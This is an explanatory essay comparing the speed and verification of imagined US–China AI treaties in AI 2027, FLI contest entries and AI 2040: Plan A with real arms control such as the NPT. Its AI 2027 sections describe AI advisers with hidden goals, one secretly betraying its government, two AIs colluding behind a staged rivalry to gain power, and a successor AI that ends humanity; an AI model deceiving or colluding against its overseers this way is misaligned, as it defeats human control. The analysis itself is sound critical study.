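# Sudden AI treaties in imagined futures, compared with how arms control agreements formed

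## How a treaty is made and how the cases are measured

In arms control, rival states agree to limit, ban or disclose weapons or military activities. Most of its modern history concerns nuclear weapons. In the 2020s, people who study artificial intelligence began to imagine an equivalent for AI, usually a deal between the United States and China to restrain superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. They often place these deals in stories that give dates for future events. The deals in these stories tend to come quickly, while many nuclear agreements took longer.

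In *AI 2027*, a story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), an American and a Chinese AI system settle the terms of a treaty between their countries in July 2028, and by August chip factories are already converting their production lines to enforce it. The nuclear example begins on 6 August 1945, when the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of such weapons, opened for signature almost 23 years later, on 1 July 1968 (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*).

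Comparing a month with 23 years is rather unfair, because the two periods are counted from different kinds of event. Knowing how states make treaties helps explain why.

### From proposal to entry into force

One or more governments propose a treaty. Delegates then negotiate the text, arguing over definitions, numbers, inspections and who has to join. By signing, governments accept the text and declare that they intend to be bound by it. For most arms treaties, signing does not yet bind them fully. Each state must first ratify the treaty by approving it under its own constitution and formally confirming this to the others. The treaty enters into force, and becomes law for its parties, once the conditions in its text are met.

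In the United States, the President needs the Senate's consent to ratify a treaty, and the process can be slow. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the procedure. The President submits the treaty to the Senate, where it goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee may report it back favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation. If the committee doesn't act, the treaty remains pending, even from one Congress to the next. On the floor, senators can amend the text by simple majority. They then consider a resolution of ratification, to which they can attach reservations and understandings. The resolution needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present and voting, so 34 can block a treaty if all 100 vote. As the Senate's reference page *Treaties* puts it, "The Senate does not ratify treaties". The President does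 so after a successful vote, and may take some time over it.

The NPT took about 20 months to go from signature to entry into force. The US State Department's copy of the text, the Bureau of Nonproliferation's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), lists the American dates. The United States signed on 1 July 1968, the Senate gave its consent on 13 March 1969, and the President ratified on 24 November 1969. The government deposited the ratification on 5 March 1970, the day the treaty entered into force. Article IX required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and 40 more states before the treaty could take effect, according to the history page *In the World*.

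So the NPT has at least two plausible finishing dates, 20 months apart. The signature date is better for comparing speeds because it marks when the rivals agreed, and what happens afterward depends heavily on domestic politics. The drawback is that some signed treaties never enter into force. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on strategic weapons in 1979, but the United States never ratified it.

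### Treaties and political commitments

The National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* uses "treaty" in the American sense, for an agreement that a President submits to the Senate. Many agreements between governments take other forms. An executive agreement does not go to the Senate but can still bind the country under international law. In a political commitment, governments state what they will do, sometimes in great detail, but take on no legal duty to do it.

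The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment, though people often call it a treaty. Scott Alexander does so in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he rightly notes that it did not last long. The United States joined the deal without a Senate vote, and President Trump did not need one to withdraw in May 2018.

A political commitment can be made in days, while a treaty needs a text, signatures and a legislature's approval, so a comparison of speeds that mixes the two will mislead. The legal difference between them is easy to overstate, because no police force enforces a treaty and most arms treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice. The imagined cases also blur the line. In *AI 2027*, both sides agree and start replacing chips in the same month, with no Senate vote in the story, so its "treaty" looks more like an executive agreement.

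### Why rivals check on each other

States that negotiate arms control distrust each other, so much of the bargaining is about verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement. Suppose two states promise to stop at 1,000 missiles each. If both keep the promise, both are safer and save money. If one secretly builds 2,000, the honest state ends up worse off than if it had never signed, because without the promise it would have kept building too. A government that cannot detect cheating therefore has good reason to refuse the deal, even if it would prefer mutual restraint and does not intend to cheat. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, applied the same reasoning to the United States and China in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

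The nuclear powers developed several ways to check compliance. National technical means are the satellites, seismometers and other instruments a state uses to watch a rival without entering its territory. On-site inspection puts inspectors inside the rival's facilities, where they can learn more but the host has more secrets to lose. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection of civilian nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* notes that the IAEA verifies compliance with the NPT.

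Monitoring AI mostly means monitoring compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe four options in an appendix. Spies and satellites could look for large training runs, but a rival might hide one on a well-guarded server. Inspectors could confirm that chips are switched off, which is the most reliable check but hugely expensive. Tamper-resistant devices attached to the chips could report what the chips are doing, provided each side helps design the devices and supervises their installation. Better lie detectors might one day allow each government to question the other's officials, though politicians have clear reasons to resist this.

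A check only has to catch violations big enough to matter, early enough for the other side to respond. What counts as big enough depends on the terms of the deal, and a total ban can need stricter checking than a partial one. The same appendix gives the example of a country that hides 5% of its compute. Under a complete shutdown, the hidden chips can do research at roughly 5% of the old speed, which is tolerable for a while but eventually rewards whichever side is better at smuggling. If the big data centres instead keep running under supervision, they have 19 times the capacity of the hidden chips, so the country gains much less by cheating.

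### Forecasts, recommendations and contest entries

"Fiction" is a loose word for these stories, because most were written to forecast, to advise or to enter a competition rather than to entertain.

*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a scenario, a dated and detailed story of a possible future. Its web version states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy". The AI Futures Project, the research group that Kokotajlo runs, says it wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without steering towards any particular ending. That is true of the first ending, in which the race continues and humanity loses. The group added a second, "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome, and admits in a footnote that this one was harder to write because it was trying to reach a good result from a difficult position. The July 2028 treaty belongs to the slowdown ending. Because that ending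 had to turn out well, the treaty is weaker evidence of what the group expects than the word "forecast" suggests. The group does not endorse it as a plan either.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, has the same year-by-year form, but its authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". It centres on an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. In the interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said that the story simply assumes the government does what the authors recommend. Alexander, who did some of the writing, is more exact in Astral Codex Ten. He says that America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America whenever doing so benefits them.

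The contest entries come from the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, which drew 144 teams. Each team had to construct a coherent imagined world with a timeline from 2022 to 2045. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, required that by 2045 artificial general intelligence had existed for at least five years, the United States, the European Union and China were in an uneasy balance, there had been no major war, and the future looked bright. Entries had to be plausible and consistent, but they did not have to follow the most probable path. A team may therefore have included a treaty because it needed to explain a peace that the rules already required.

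A forecaster who gives a high probability to something very unlikely has made a mistake, but advice can be sound even when people are unlikely to follow it. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking is not wrong just because most patients carry on. The doctor is claiming that if the patient stops, the results will be better than the alternatives. By August 2026 Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the chance that policymakers adopt Plan A from 15% to 18%. The remaining 82% chance that they don't adopt it is a reason to have a second plan ready, but not an argument against Plan A.

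A detailed story is unlikely to come true in full, even when each step is likely. If a story has twenty independent steps, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them happen is about 12%. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a scenario in which nothing unlikely happened would be even less likely.

Recommendations can also fail in ways that don't depend on how likely Washington is to follow them. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes two that bear directly on treaties. One is inconsistency. In a draft of the project's own scenario, the United States and China agreed to a pause before much of the technology for verifying it existed. When the writers noticed this, they added a crash programme to develop the technology in an earlier year. The other failure is an actor that ignores its own incentives for no stated reason, such as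 a country that signs a deal and never looks for a way out. A critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, raises a third objection, that Plan A lacks decision procedures for the parties to the deal.

Plan A can assume that the United States will act wisely, because its advice is for the United States, but it cannot assume that China will consent, so the probability that other parties will agree still matters. If China would refuse the terms, the advice is bad, however wise the President is. The history of real negotiations between rivals can help in judging whether China would accept them.

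### Six measures

Six measures put the imagined and the real agreements on the same scale.

1. The time from recognised danger to signature. A danger counts as recognised once governments have plain evidence of it, which is usually later than the first warnings from specialists.
2. The time from first formal talks to signature, where formal talks means that governments are exchanging proposals on the subject the agreement ends up covering.
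3. Breadth: which weapons or activities the agreement limits, where, and for which states.
4. The means of checking, from none at all to permanent inspectors.
5. What was already in place when talks began. This includes earlier agreements, working instruments, trained inspectors and direct lines between leaders. It also includes parity, a rough balance of forces, so that neither side gives up a decisive lead by accepting limits.
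6. How long the agreement lasted, from entry into force until it expired or a major party stopped complying.

The last measure is duration, and the final duration of an agreement still in force is unknown. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Heath-Brown, 2015) records that the NPT had an initial term of 25 years and that its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. The author of an imagined treaty chooses its duration and speed, so those figures can reveal what authors assume about treaties but are not evidence of how treaties behave.

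### Where the clock starts

The first two measures both end at signature, but they can differ greatly for the same treaty. The NPT has three reasonable starting points: the bombing of Hiroshima, which made the danger plain; October 1958, when Ireland proposed a UN resolution against the further spread of nuclear weapons; and August 1965, when the United States put a draft treaty before the disarmament conference in Geneva.

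| Clock starts at | Years to signature (1 July 1968) | Years to entry into force (5 March 1970) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | 22.9 | 24.6 |
| Irish proposal, October 1958 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| US draft treaty, August 1965 | 2.9 | 4.5 |

The NPT took 23 years or under three, depending on where the count starts, and both figures are correct. The longer one measures how long the world lived with the danger before it had this protection, but it includes years in which diplomats were working on quite different proposals, or on nothing. The shorter one measures how long the bargaining took, and leaves out the years in which governments came to accept that there was something to bargain about. The NPT would look faster still if the count started on 24 August 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Non-Proliferation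 Treaty*. The treaty was signed just over ten months later.

*AI 2027* has the same ambiguity. Its two AI systems need less than a month to reach a treaty, but human diplomats in the story had already debated a deal without result in December 2027, seven months before the treaty. The real treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, which is about 275 times as long as the AIs' month. Counted from the start of diplomacy in both cases, the real treaty took 35 months and the fictional one seven, so the real one took five times as long.

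## Treaties in the 2045 worldbuilding contest and in AI 2027

The oldest of these imagined treaties date from 2022, when the Future of Life Institute held its worldbuilding contest. The institute thought most stories about AI were bleak and offered up to $100,000 in prizes for hopeful ones. Contestants in effect had to write hopeful stories, and this shaped the treaties they imagined.

### A future that had to be peaceful

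The Future of Life Institute's contest rules fixed the main features of 2045 in advance. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task better than a person, had existed for at least five years. The great powers were in an uneasy balance, and India, Africa and South America were rising powers. There had been no major war or other global catastrophe.

A treaty is one of the more obvious ways to explain such a peace, so treaties should appear in the entries more often than the contestants would expect in reality.

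An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a strong AI treaty has a 10% chance of happening, and that peace follows in 80% of futures with a treaty and 20% of futures without one. Out of 100 futures, 10 have a treaty, and 8 of those are peaceful. Of the 90 without a treaty, 18 are peaceful. The contest only accepted stories set in peaceful futures, so a team that gave a treaty a 10% chance would find one in 8 of the 26 futures it could describe, or about 31%.

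Some people thought the rules were nearly impossible to satisfy. Mako Yass, who won first prize, recalls in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine*, a podcast interview about his entry, that these complaints were much of what attracted him. He thought their argument was good but had holes he could get through. Another winner, Jackson Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, described the task as telling "the most realistic possible story under a set of unrealistic constraints".

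The ban on catastrophes also limited how contestants could bring governments to cooperate. Governments have often built international institutions after disasters. They founded the United Nations, for example, at the end of a war that had killed tens of millions of people. Contestants could not use a disaster of that size, so if the governments in an entry needed a fright before they would cooperate, it had to scare everybody while hurting almost nobody. A writer can control how severe a fictional crisis becomes, but real governments can't, and a confrontation serious enough to change their minds may also turn into the war that the rules excluded.

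The contest format left little room to describe bargaining either. Teams had to list at least two events for each year and answer a set of questions in under 250 words each. A timeline entry can record that governments signed a treaty in a given year without mentioning the failed talks that came before it, so the format probably explains some of the speed of these treaties.

### Four of the eight winners

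Eight entries won prizes, and the institute made a podcast series about them, *Imagine A World*. The top three all include some worldwide agreement on AI. A fourth, the third-place winner *Hall of Mirrors*, has no treaty by 2045 in its published summaries. Three out of four is a high share, but these four are only half of the winners, and only one of the three agreements is clearly a treaty between rival states.

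| Entry | Agreement and date | Trigger | Who agrees | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Light* (first place) | A global alliance to develop safe AI, by 2045 | Tests show that an AI system expects human extinction | World leaders, once researchers show them the results | Examining what an AI system knows and expects |
| *Peace Through Prophecy* (joint second) | The Delhi Accords, 2040 | A false alarm that nearly starts a US–China war in 2038 | The superpowers, with AI tools advising them | Control of chip supply chains and secure laboratories |
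| *Core Central* (joint second) | A shared AI system, which every government has joined by 2043 | Scares over runaway AI, then the benefits of joining | Governments, one at a time | A UN agency with human and AI staff |
| *Hall of Mirrors* (third) | None | – | – | – |

All three agreements follow a near miss or a warning, as the rules more or less guaranteed. Beyond that they have little in common.

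**Peace Through Prophecy**, which Wagner made with Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, is the entry that comes closest to arms control. In the story, China starts a campaign in 2024 to get local governments to automate their paperwork with AI. Some provinces go further and use AI to set tax rates or weigh the costs and benefits of policies. They also consult prediction markets, in which traders bet on whether a policy will work. The results are good, other countries copy the provinces to keep up, and by the late 2030s governments are unusually good at making decisions.

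Their armed forces have meanwhile put AI into everything. In 2038, American and Chinese military systems on either side of the South China Sea react to each other's ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending more aggressive deployments. For about a day each country believes the other is invading, until high-level talks ease tensions. Two years later the powers adopt the Delhi Accords. They merge all the leading AI projects into one international research effort, suppress advanced AI work outside it, and control the supply of semiconductors.

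The Accords came two years after the crisis, but Wagner gives most of the credit to the 14 years of reform before the crisis. He contrasts the response with the world's confused handling of Covid-19 and quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues that governments failed an easy test in the pandemic and that anything faster than several decades may be too fast for them. Wagner thinks that work on better government might help with AI risk by 2070 but not by 2030. The Accords are quick because he first gave his fictional world institutions that he doubts the real world will have in time. He warns readers not to treat his story, or any other entry, as a reason to think things will be fine.

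The reason he gives for the superpowers' consent is more doubtful. He argues that even if superintelligence goes well, the far future will be so strange that it will no longer make sense to speak of national winners and losers. He compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose fair rules for a society because they don't know their place in it and might end up at the bottom. But a government that leads in AI knows roughly where it stands, and may well think that its lead will decide who writes the rules. The argument works better for the country that is behind, but that country usually needs less persuading to agree to a treaty.

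In *Imagine A World* (2023), the institute summarizes the entry and asks whether governments will need "a dramatic event, such as an AI-driven war" before they take the risks seriously, though in the story a single day of panic is enough to convince them.

**To Light.** In Yass's world, evidence rather than a military scare leads to cooperation. Researchers learn to read an AI system's beliefs without going through the part of it that talks to people, so they can ask it about the future and get something like an honest answer. The interviewer in the Future of Life Institute's podcast gives the example of a team reporting that a new system expects humans to be extinct within 50 years of its release. The shock leads to the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence, a global alliance whose members develop the technology together in secure virtual spaces.

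This can work with an unreliable test, as long as the test shows clearly, at least once, that somebody has built a system that would do something terrible. Many governments would find that more persuasive than an abstract argument, and it would be the kind of plain evidence that marks when a danger becomes recognised.

The test, however, checks only AI systems that researchers already have. An arms control agreement also needs a way to find the systems that a rival has hidden. A government could accept every result and still fear that another country was secretly training an AI system, and it might even race harder because it now knew how powerful such a system could be. Yass answers mostly by imagining social change. By 2037 in his story, the average user spends almost 90% of waking hours in virtual reality, through something like ordinary glasses, and people meet across organisations so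 freely that he wonders how anyone could still run an arms race. But secret weapons programmes have always depended on keeping a few people quiet, and it is hard to see why easier conversation would end that. Yass says that most of his story is about how hard such an alliance is to build, and that we probably couldn't build one yet.

**Core Central** is the slowest of the three entries and the least like a treaty. Seven researchers at the University of Cambridge wrote it, most of them at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Early in their timeline, a few AI systems run out of control, which leads governments to spend more on safety. According to reading notes from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, countries also require AI systems to be safe and explainable, and impose sanctions on nations that refuse. The notes are rough, and their writer admits they gave up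 on understanding the rest of the plot, so the sanctions are the least certain part of this account.

After AGI arrives in 2040, countries join a single AI system that helps them govern. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* interview, John Burden, one of the team, describes the outcome as almost unintentional cooperation. The same system advises every member, so it looks for choices that suit all of them. Members prosper, their neighbours notice, and by 2043 every government has joined. The timeline ends just before a vote on whether to merge all countries into one.

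In this world, governments join one by one, each for its own advantage, as countries join a trading bloc, without negotiating a text. This avoids the hardest step in arms control, which is getting two rivals to give something up at the same time. But some leaders would lose by joining, which is also an old problem. Burden says that dictators would probably have to give up their unchecked power, yet in his story every dictator has joined within three years of AGI. He argues that a leader would find it hard to turn down a better standard of living for the population while the neighbours enjoyed it, but many real dictators have done so for decades. Burden also mentions the gap in power that opens between members and outsiders, and says he is still not sure how he feels about that part of the story.

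The checking in *Core Central* is also unusual because inspectors watch the shared AI rather than the member states. According to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a new UN agency called the Preservation and Alignment Organisation makes sure that the system takes account of values from around the world. The AI system founded the agency, which employs about 10,000 people and has some AI officers. In 2045 people are still campaigning for independent local systems, and Burden expects secessionist movements to continue.

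The remaining entry, **Hall of Mirrors**, shows that a contestant could follow the rules without a treaty. The Future of Life Institute describes a world in which somebody develops AGI but keeps it at a distance from everyday life, while narrower AI changes everything else. Inequality persists, and people live in separate media bubbles with irreconcilable views. Wagner praised the entry's pessimism about society's leading institutions in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. It is harder to imagine those institutions agreeing on a treaty, and the author found another way to keep the peace.

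### Where human diplomacy stops in AI 2027

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, three years after the contest, and did not have to end in peace. It also lacks the rough balance of power that the contest rules provided. In mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, much of it smuggled or out of date. Its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain, the fictional American leader. China's General Secretary responds by starting to nationalise the country's AI research.

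The imbalance affects all the diplomacy that follows. A pause would freeze the race with America ahead, but it would also stop America from turning a lead of months into a permanent one. China, which is behind, has more to gain from a pause, and in the story it wants one.

By August 2027 American officials are asking what an arms control treaty for AI might look like and how it would be monitored. In October the public learns from a leak that OpenBrain's newest system may be dangerous. European leaders demand a pause, and China, India, Israel and Russia join them. An American committee then has to decide whether OpenBrain should continue or slow down, and the story splits into its two endings at this point.

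In December 2027 of the slowdown ending, other countries propose a worldwide pause. If that proves impossible, they suggest an international project to build safe superintelligence, or a monitoring agency modelled on the IAEA. Some Americans would welcome a deal with China, while others don't want to give up their lead to a totalitarian rival. They agree to try diplomacy first, since they can always turn to confrontation later.

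The President and the General Secretary make no progress in a remote meeting. Neither trusts the other or knows how to verify a deal. Even with the best surveillance, each side would have to consider that the other might have a secret data centre running a superhuman hacker. A side that can't rule this out has a reason to cheat first. Missiles posed the same problem, but AI makes it harder because a data centre is easier to hide than a missile field and one hidden programme might be enough to win.

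The leaders try again at a summit in June 2028. Both governments now take advice from very capable AIs. America's is Safer-4, which its engineers have built to be trustworthy. China's is DeepCent-2, which has goals that the Chinese leadership doesn't know about. On the first day the General Secretary, on DeepCent-2's advice, demands half of the computing power in America's data centres. Safer-4 tells the President that China is bluffing. On the second day dozens of experts join the talks, and some propose a joint research project. Safer-4 objects that neither country could prove it had closed its own programme, and presents a detailed plan for tamper-evident chips that could enforce a treaty. The summit ends with a few minor concessions.

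In *AI 2027*, the December meeting is a failure of human diplomacy, but the failure of the June summit isn't entirely human. By then the two AIs dominate the discussion through the people who speak for them, and one of them is working against the government it advises.

The story also gives diplomacy very little time. One remote meeting and one summit, six months apart, would be a slow start to most real negotiations. The United States put forward its draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1965, and seven months later the two superpowers were still 17 months away from submitting identical texts. Anyone judging those talks at that point would have called them a failure too. The story's premise is that AI improves so fast that seven months is a very long time. Whether or not that is right, the failure of the fictional talks depends as much on the forecast of AI progress as on any view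 about diplomats.

### The treaty the two AIs write

In July 2028, Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 negotiate between themselves. America would win a war within a few years, which gives Safer-4 leverage, but DeepCent-2 controls enough of China to make that war extremely bloody. Both would prefer to avoid it, so they design a treaty that reflects their relative strength.

In the public part of the deal, America guarantees Chinese sovereignty and makes concessions that look huge but are small compared with what it expects to gain from superintelligence. China gives up its AI project. In the secret part, DeepCent-2 will betray the Chinese leadership and take away its ability to wage war. In return, DeepCent-2 gets resources of its own, mostly in deep space, which America promises to leave alone.

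The two AIs spend several weeks explaining the treaty to the people they work for. Only the American leaders learn about all of it. The President would rather defeat China outright, and the General Secretary would rather fight on, but both publics want peace, and both leaders agree to the treaty. Some experts worry that human review means little when superhumanly persuasive AIs wrote the text and every reviewer is consulting an AI.

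In August, factories begin to make the new chips, which will report their activity to both sides and run only a treaty-enforcing AI called Consensus-1. Once there are enough of them, each country is to send its old chips to neutral countries for destruction. The changeover will take about a year, so the treaty's main safeguard is missing when the two sides have the least reason to trust each other. A real negotiator would want to know what happens in the meantime. In the story, the two AIs have already reached an agreement, so the chips matter less than they appear to.

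Measured on the same scale as real agreements, the July treaty comes nine months after the danger is recognised, if the leak in October 2027 marks that point. It covers nearly every advanced chip in both countries, and the checking is continuous and automatic. It builds on no earlier AI agreement, and the two sides are not at parity. Its guarantee of sovereignty protects China's rulers for roughly two years, until protests break out in about 2030, DeepCent-2 keeps its secret promise, and the government falls in a bloodless coup.

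The two governments in the story can't change what Consensus-1 enforces, even if both want to. They believe they can change it by acting together, and so think they have kept a way out, as parties to most real arms treaties do. A treaty that can't be changed would solve the problem of withdrawal, but a government that understood the terms would be unlikely to sign it.

The July treaty seems to have come about through betrayal more than through a superhuman intelligence finding a bargain that people had missed. Safer-4 had already presented its plan for treaty chips at the June summit, and the summit still failed. In July, China's negotiator betrayed China. A human ambassador who secretly promised to overthrow their own government for personal gain could also reach agreement quickly.

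In the story, China's leaders accept the treaty because they don't know what they are accepting. This is quite a powerful warning about relying on AI advisers. But the story offers very little as a model for a treaty between America and China, because it doesn't show how two governments that distrust each other could find terms that both would knowingly accept.

### The sham deal in the race ending

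In the other ending, China offers a pause in 2027, but the United States refuses and keeps racing. Both countries then hand more and more of their economies and armed forces to AI, each citing the other's actions as justification. By 2029 they have built vast arsenals and seem close to war.

A treaty then appears to rescue them. The two sides agree to end the arms race and use AI for the good of everyone, and their AIs jointly design a successor, also called Consensus-1, to replace the existing systems and keep the peace. People celebrate, but neither country's AI is loyal to its government, and the two AIs could have made a deal at any time. The rivalry was useful to them because it persuaded people to hand over authority and resources. Consensus-1 is a compromise between the two AIs' aims, weighted by how much power each holds. It leaves out human interests, and humanity doesn't survive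 the following year.

To government officials, the treaties in the two endings look much the same. In each, AIs draft the terms, a jointly designed AI enforces them, new hardware provides reassurance, and the public is delighted. One treaty leads to prosperity and the other to extinction, depending on whether America's AI is trustworthy, which nobody could learn from the text. The officials who worried about hidden data centres in December 2027 no longer need to check the rival's chips, but they now need to verify that the AI negotiating for them is trustworthy.

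### Letting AIs do the negotiating

With an AI negotiator, a writer can explain how talks that normally take years finish in weeks. The writer also doesn't have to invent the concession that satisfies both sides, since readers will accept that a superintelligence thought of one. Milder versions of the device appear throughout the contest entries. In *Peace Through Prophecy*, AI tools make governments wise enough to negotiate for themselves. In *Core Central*, one AI advises everybody, so the bargaining happens inside it. *AI 2027* goes furthest and removes people from the talks entirely. These stories can't show whether real AI systems could speed up negotiation or inspection.

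The device also changes the treaty's purpose. People usually want an AI treaty to give researchers time to learn how to make the technology safe before it becomes too powerful. A treaty that depends on a trustworthy superhuman negotiator can't serve that purpose, because by the time such a negotiator exists, somebody has already solved the problem. In the slowdown ending, American engineers build a trustworthy system in the first half of 2028, and the treaty follows in July. The decision to slow down and the engineering done as a result save America's population. The treaty mostly determines how the two countries, and the two AIs, will divide what comes next.

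Wagner reversed the order, placing his Delhi Accords a few years before anyone discovers truly superhuman designs. He wrote that most proposals he had seen would first build a safe superintelligence and then use it to stop rivals from building dangerous ones. He wanted to explore how cooperation between governments could allow more time for the technical work. Having the treaty come first suits the purpose of arms control better, although his scenario relies on years of good government and a very convenient false alarm to bring the accords about.

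*AI 2027* does not recommend its slowdown ending, which it describes as resting on optimistic technical assumptions. Read as a forecast, the treaty is a guess about what happens if people fail to agree before the AIs become better negotiators than they are. It implies that people are rather unlikely to reach an agreement themselves in the time available.

The team tried to write an ending closer to its own hopes, but that ending didn't appear in *AI 2027*. In it, both countries' leading projects stop when they find strong evidence that their systems are dangerously misaligned. People then lead negotiations for a treaty in which the two governments pause the development of AI smarter than humans and limit compute to enforce the pause. The pause might last from one year to 20, or longer, while the best researchers work on safety. A pause that people negotiate for themselves is central to *AI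 2040: Plan A*.

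## The negotiated slowdown in AI 2040: Plan A

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, politicians and officials negotiate a pause before any AI system can do it for them. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in July 2026, and Thomas Larsen led the work. According to the project's announcement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Larsen said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

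The Planned Obsolescence post *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as fundamentally an arms control deal. It reads more like one than the treaties in the contest or in *AI 2027* do, because more than a dozen supplements explain how its parts would work. The story assumes that the US will act wisely but not that China will consent, so the writers had to find reasons for China to agree and a way for two governments to make a deal even though each expects the other to cheat.

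### What alarms Washington, and why China agrees

In the scenario, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, but the AI race continues. By 2028 AI companies are among the largest in the world and may be spending more on data centres than the United States spends on its armed forces, so AI dominates the presidential election. The US government has also been through several of what Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls "Mythos moments", after the Anthropic model that alarmed officials in 2026, and these convince it that it is losing control of events. But analysts keep warning that if America slows down alone, China will gain a dangerous advantage.

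The candidates debate five plans, which Mowshowitz lists. Plan D is to race to superintelligence. Plan C is to race but give up some of the lead to work on safety. Plan B is for America to sabotage foreign projects to gain time. Plan S is to shut everything down. Plan A is to make a deal with China, and the unnamed winner of the election pursues it in 2029.

Kokotajlo has since told Lawfare that he may regret having nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal with China. He thinks China is more likely to join a scheme that America already runs at home, whereas China hawks tend to say that America can't regulate AI until China does the same. American negotiators would then also have trained inspectors and some experience of what goes wrong.

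In the scenario, China agrees partly because its leaders share many of Washington's fears. They think AI is moving too fast and disrupting society, and they can't rule out that it will kill everyone. China is also behind. By 2029 America has better AI and much more compute, which will widen its lead, so a tie that both sides enforce is better for China than continuing a race it would probably lose.

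This explains China's consent but makes America's harder to understand, since the United States gives up its lead. Kokotajlo argues that the leader is in danger too. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he compared the deal with nuclear non-proliferation, where the leading power also restrained itself. But a country has little to fear from its own missiles, and a president can't use them to become dictator at home. He thinks superintelligence could make someone a dictator, and that under present conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on the people who built them. If American leaders believed this, they would have a reason to stop that didn't depend on China. The deal can therefore work without parity, but only if the leading government fears its own technology about as much as it fears its rival.

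### A halt first, and the bargaining afterwards

*A short summary of AI 2040*, which quotes the scenario at length, describes an agreement that comes in stages. Each country first declares its compute. The whole world then stops training new AI models, but companies keep running the models they already have. Long negotiations follow, and training resumes only when the governments have agreed on joint regulation.

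Halting training before negotiating detailed rules is sensible because governments can agree to stop all training without settling which kinds of research are dangerous, and a simple ban is easier to check than a complicated permit. The halt also removes the pressure that ruined diplomacy in *AI 2027*, where the race continued during talks. But it keeps America in first place and China in second, so America has less reason to finish the talks.

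The joint regulation depends on what AI 2040: Plan A calls total research transparency. Companies must publish how they design and train their most advanced models, but their customers' conversations are not made public. They also don't publish the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, because a secret project could use them to catch up and terrorists could remove the safeguards. Each government regulates its own companies, and everyone else can see whether it is doing so. Smaller countries have little real say, but they join in return for data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

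From the early 2030s, both countries build more capable AI under a capability ceiling that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and put enormous numbers of these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI's goals match people's. They build more capable AI only after this work succeeds, around 2040. Even during the slowdown, according to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s, and the economy roughly doubles every year.

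If Washington recognises the danger during the 2028 campaign, the first agreement in AI 2040: Plan A takes about a year, and the full regulation perhaps two or three more. The regulation covers nearly all the world's AI chips, uses permanent inspectors, and has no significant earlier AI agreement to build on. No nuclear arms control agreement has been both as fast and as broad.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that Plan A would look less like a single signing ceremony and more like the alliance between America and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. The two countries had been close to enemies and never fully trusted each other, but they planned a war together. The comparison fairly shows that governments can cooperate quickly without a treaty. But America tried to keep the atomic bomb, the closest wartime equivalent to advanced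 AI, from its ally. Kokotajlo partly acknowledges this difficulty by mentioning Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, America's secret programme to build the bomb.

### Finding the chips

*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a deal that would be safe to sign even if the other side tried as hard as it could to cheat. Alexander describes three steps for achieving this in Astral Codex Ten.

The first is joint control of new chips. Few companies, among them Nvidia in America and Huawei in China, can design advanced AI chips, and few factories can make them. All these companies and factories are in the two countries or in places that depend heavily on one of the two. The governments tell these firms to supply only licensed customers, and each sends inspectors into the other's factories.

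The two countries then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres the size of small towns, which use as much electricity as a power plant produces and are very hard to hide. Investigators can trace most of the others through chip companies' sales records. AI 2040: Plan A estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way.

In the last step, both countries move their chips to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it. During the halt, this equipment has to distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, while inference mostly does not, so the traffic between chips can show whether they are being used for training.

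Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet, and Alexander says it would take one to two years to have ready. The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of a new data centre. These sums are small for an industry that may be spending more than the Pentagon in the scenario.

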